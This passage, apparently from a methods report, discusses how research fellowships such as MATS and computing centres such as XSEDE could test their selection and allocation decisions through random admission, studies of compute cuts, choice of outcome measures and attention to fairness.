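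This takes far more people. Suppose, as in the outside-wage example, that *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are equally spread out and correlate at 0.8. Detecting a validity of 0.3 for added value then takes about 220 random places if the programme follows a very large number of rejected applicants, and about 440 if it follows only one for each random fellow. MATS would need 18 cohorts to provide even 220 random places, or about six years at three cohorts a year. Several fellowships could reach that number sooner by pooling their results.

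The programme can track applicants with little effort by looking up their papers and jobs in public records, whereas surveys will mostly reach those who are doing well or still feel friendly towards it. Following only people who reapply is worse, because those whose research went badly may never try again, which can make rejection seem to help applicants.

### What extra compute adds

A computing centre that cuts requests can learn from the cuts. Reviewers for XSEDE, the American predecessor of ACCESS, recommended how much computing time each project needed without knowing how much was available. Staff then used a formula to fit the recommendations to the supply. In *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, Boudou and McKeon (2024) compared 711 projects, adjusting for the amount recommended, the share of National Science Foundation funding, the field and the year. The remaining differences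 in the cuts depended mainly on how busy the machines were, which should have little to do with how promising a project was.

Receiving an extra 10 percentage points of the recommended computing time led to about 15% more papers. Going from 59% of the recommendation to all of it, a 69% increase in computing time, led to about 60% more papers. The increase would have been only 30% if output rose with the square root of compute, as in the earlier case for scaled awards. If Boudou and McKeon are right, spreading compute thinly loses more output than that example suggested.

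Their estimate may be too high. They left out projects with no recorded papers and found most of the papers by searching for acknowledgements of XSEDE. A team that does more of its work on XSEDE's machines has more reason to acknowledge them, even if it publishes no more papers in total. The projects with more computing time also covered less popular topics. Their papers appeared in journals of similar standing, but the least-cited paper from each project received fewer citations.

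For AI research, the evidence is only correlational. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that described their hardware in enough detail, the 20% with the most powerful GPUs had 84% to 90% of the computing power each year but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Ten times more computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citations. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) also found only a modest correlation between citations and the number of GPUs, and a stronger one for total computing power. Both studies compare projects with very different needs, so neither can show what a particular project would lose if it got less computing power.

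None of these studies tests reviewers' scores. A centre could test them by randomly raising some awards by 10 percentage points and lowering others by the same amount. If the extra compute produced more among high-scoring projects than among low-scoring ones, the scores would be useful for deciding who gets more. If the requests were similar in size, the experiment would use no more compute in total.

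### Choosing an outcome

All of these designs need some measure of success, and the quickest ones tend to be furthest from the value of the work.

| Outcome | When available | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Use of compute | Immediately | Users can run jobs of little value |
| Mentors' ratings | End of the programme | General impressions, and differences between mentors |
| Employment | Months to years | Employers may reward the credential itself |
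| Publications | Often two years or more | Favours work that is easy to publish |

MATS can check its mentors' ratings against reviewers' scores for a research plan that fellows write during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between the ratings and the scores of 0.23 in cohort 7 (72 fellows), 0.11 in cohort 8 (98 fellows) and 0.06 in cohort 9 (86 fellows). The average is about 0.13, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.25. If both were equally accurate measures of the same quality, with unrelated errors, each would correlate with that quality at only √0.13, or about 0.36.

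Mentors' ratings and reviewers' plan scores agreed only weakly. They may measure different qualities, and the reviewers' rubric changed between cohorts. The plan scores also had almost no correlation with whether fellows later published. MATS concludes that mentors' ratings are the better measure, but weak agreement between two measures can't show which one is less accurate.

The experiment must be much larger if it measures the outcome inaccurately. If ratings of the work correlate at 0.5 with its value, a ranking with a validity of 0.3 will appear to have a validity of 0.15. The number of random places needed then rises from 85 to about 350, or from 23 to about 90 if the programme compares fellows in those places with ranked fellows.

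Publication records take time to become informative. MATS's alumni tracker shows at least one paper for 76% of the people listed under cohort 6 and 59% of those listed under cohort 8, who had had less time to publish. Within the same cohort, a programme should therefore compare fellows chosen at random with those chosen by ranking after the same interval.

Employment data can arrive sooner, but survey results depend on who replies. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that most of the 123 alumni who answered a survey worked at AI safety organisations. Public profiles would give a less biased count.

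Records of computing time are complete and immediately available, but they measure the computing a project used rather than what it produced. Knepper and Börner (2016) compared 5.4 billion processor-hours used on XSEDE between 2011 and 2015 with 2,882 papers that cited XSEDE, which is nearly 1.9 million hours per paper. A team that needs half as many hours for an equally good paper has done better, even though its recorded use is lower. Low use still helps identify awards that people never needed.

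### Fairness and delay

A random slice means rejecting some people in favour of others with lower scores. In the MATS example, those who lose out are the 12 people ranked 115th to 126th, whose scores barely differ from those of the next dozen. The programme should announce the draw before people apply, and a funder could pay for the random places as extras so that nobody loses a place. The usual process has a fairness problem too, because it rejects about 2,000 people per round using a ranking whose validity nobody has measured.

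A more serious difficulty is the burden on mentors, who would have to supervise people they hadn't chosen. A fellow who isn't ready could also have a miserable ten weeks. A minimum standard for entering the draw reduces this risk, but the results then apply only to people who meet it. Mentors also shouldn't know who came from the draw, because knowing could affect their ratings, but this is hard to arrange when they interview their own fellows.

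MATS could start with a milder version by passing a random sample of applicants to the streams without their composite scores. Mentors could still reject them. This would require only reviewing time and give results within weeks, but it would test only whether the composite agrees with mentors' choices.

Outcomes such as publications and jobs may come too late to be useful, because the programme may have changed its selection process by then. The programme can first compare mentors' ratings of fellows chosen at random with their ratings of fellows chosen by rank. With three cohorts a year, this could give a first answer within a year if the ratings are accurate, but would probably take closer to three years if they correlate with value at only 0.5. Later, the programme can check whether publications and jobs support the same conclusion.

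If a programme has kept its old applications, it can still use past results after changing its process by scoring those applications with the new rubric. MATS tried this with a simplified version of its summer 2026 LLM grading. The grades explained about 5% of the variation in past fellows' ratings, compared with about 17% for the reviewers' scores from cohort 9. The test left out most of the new rubric and covered only about 60 fellows in each of two cohorts, all of whom MATS had already selected. If the programme had records of randomly admitted fellows, it could test each new rubric on them without range restriction before using it. The main limit is that applications written before AI use was common may be a poor guide to how a rubric will work now.
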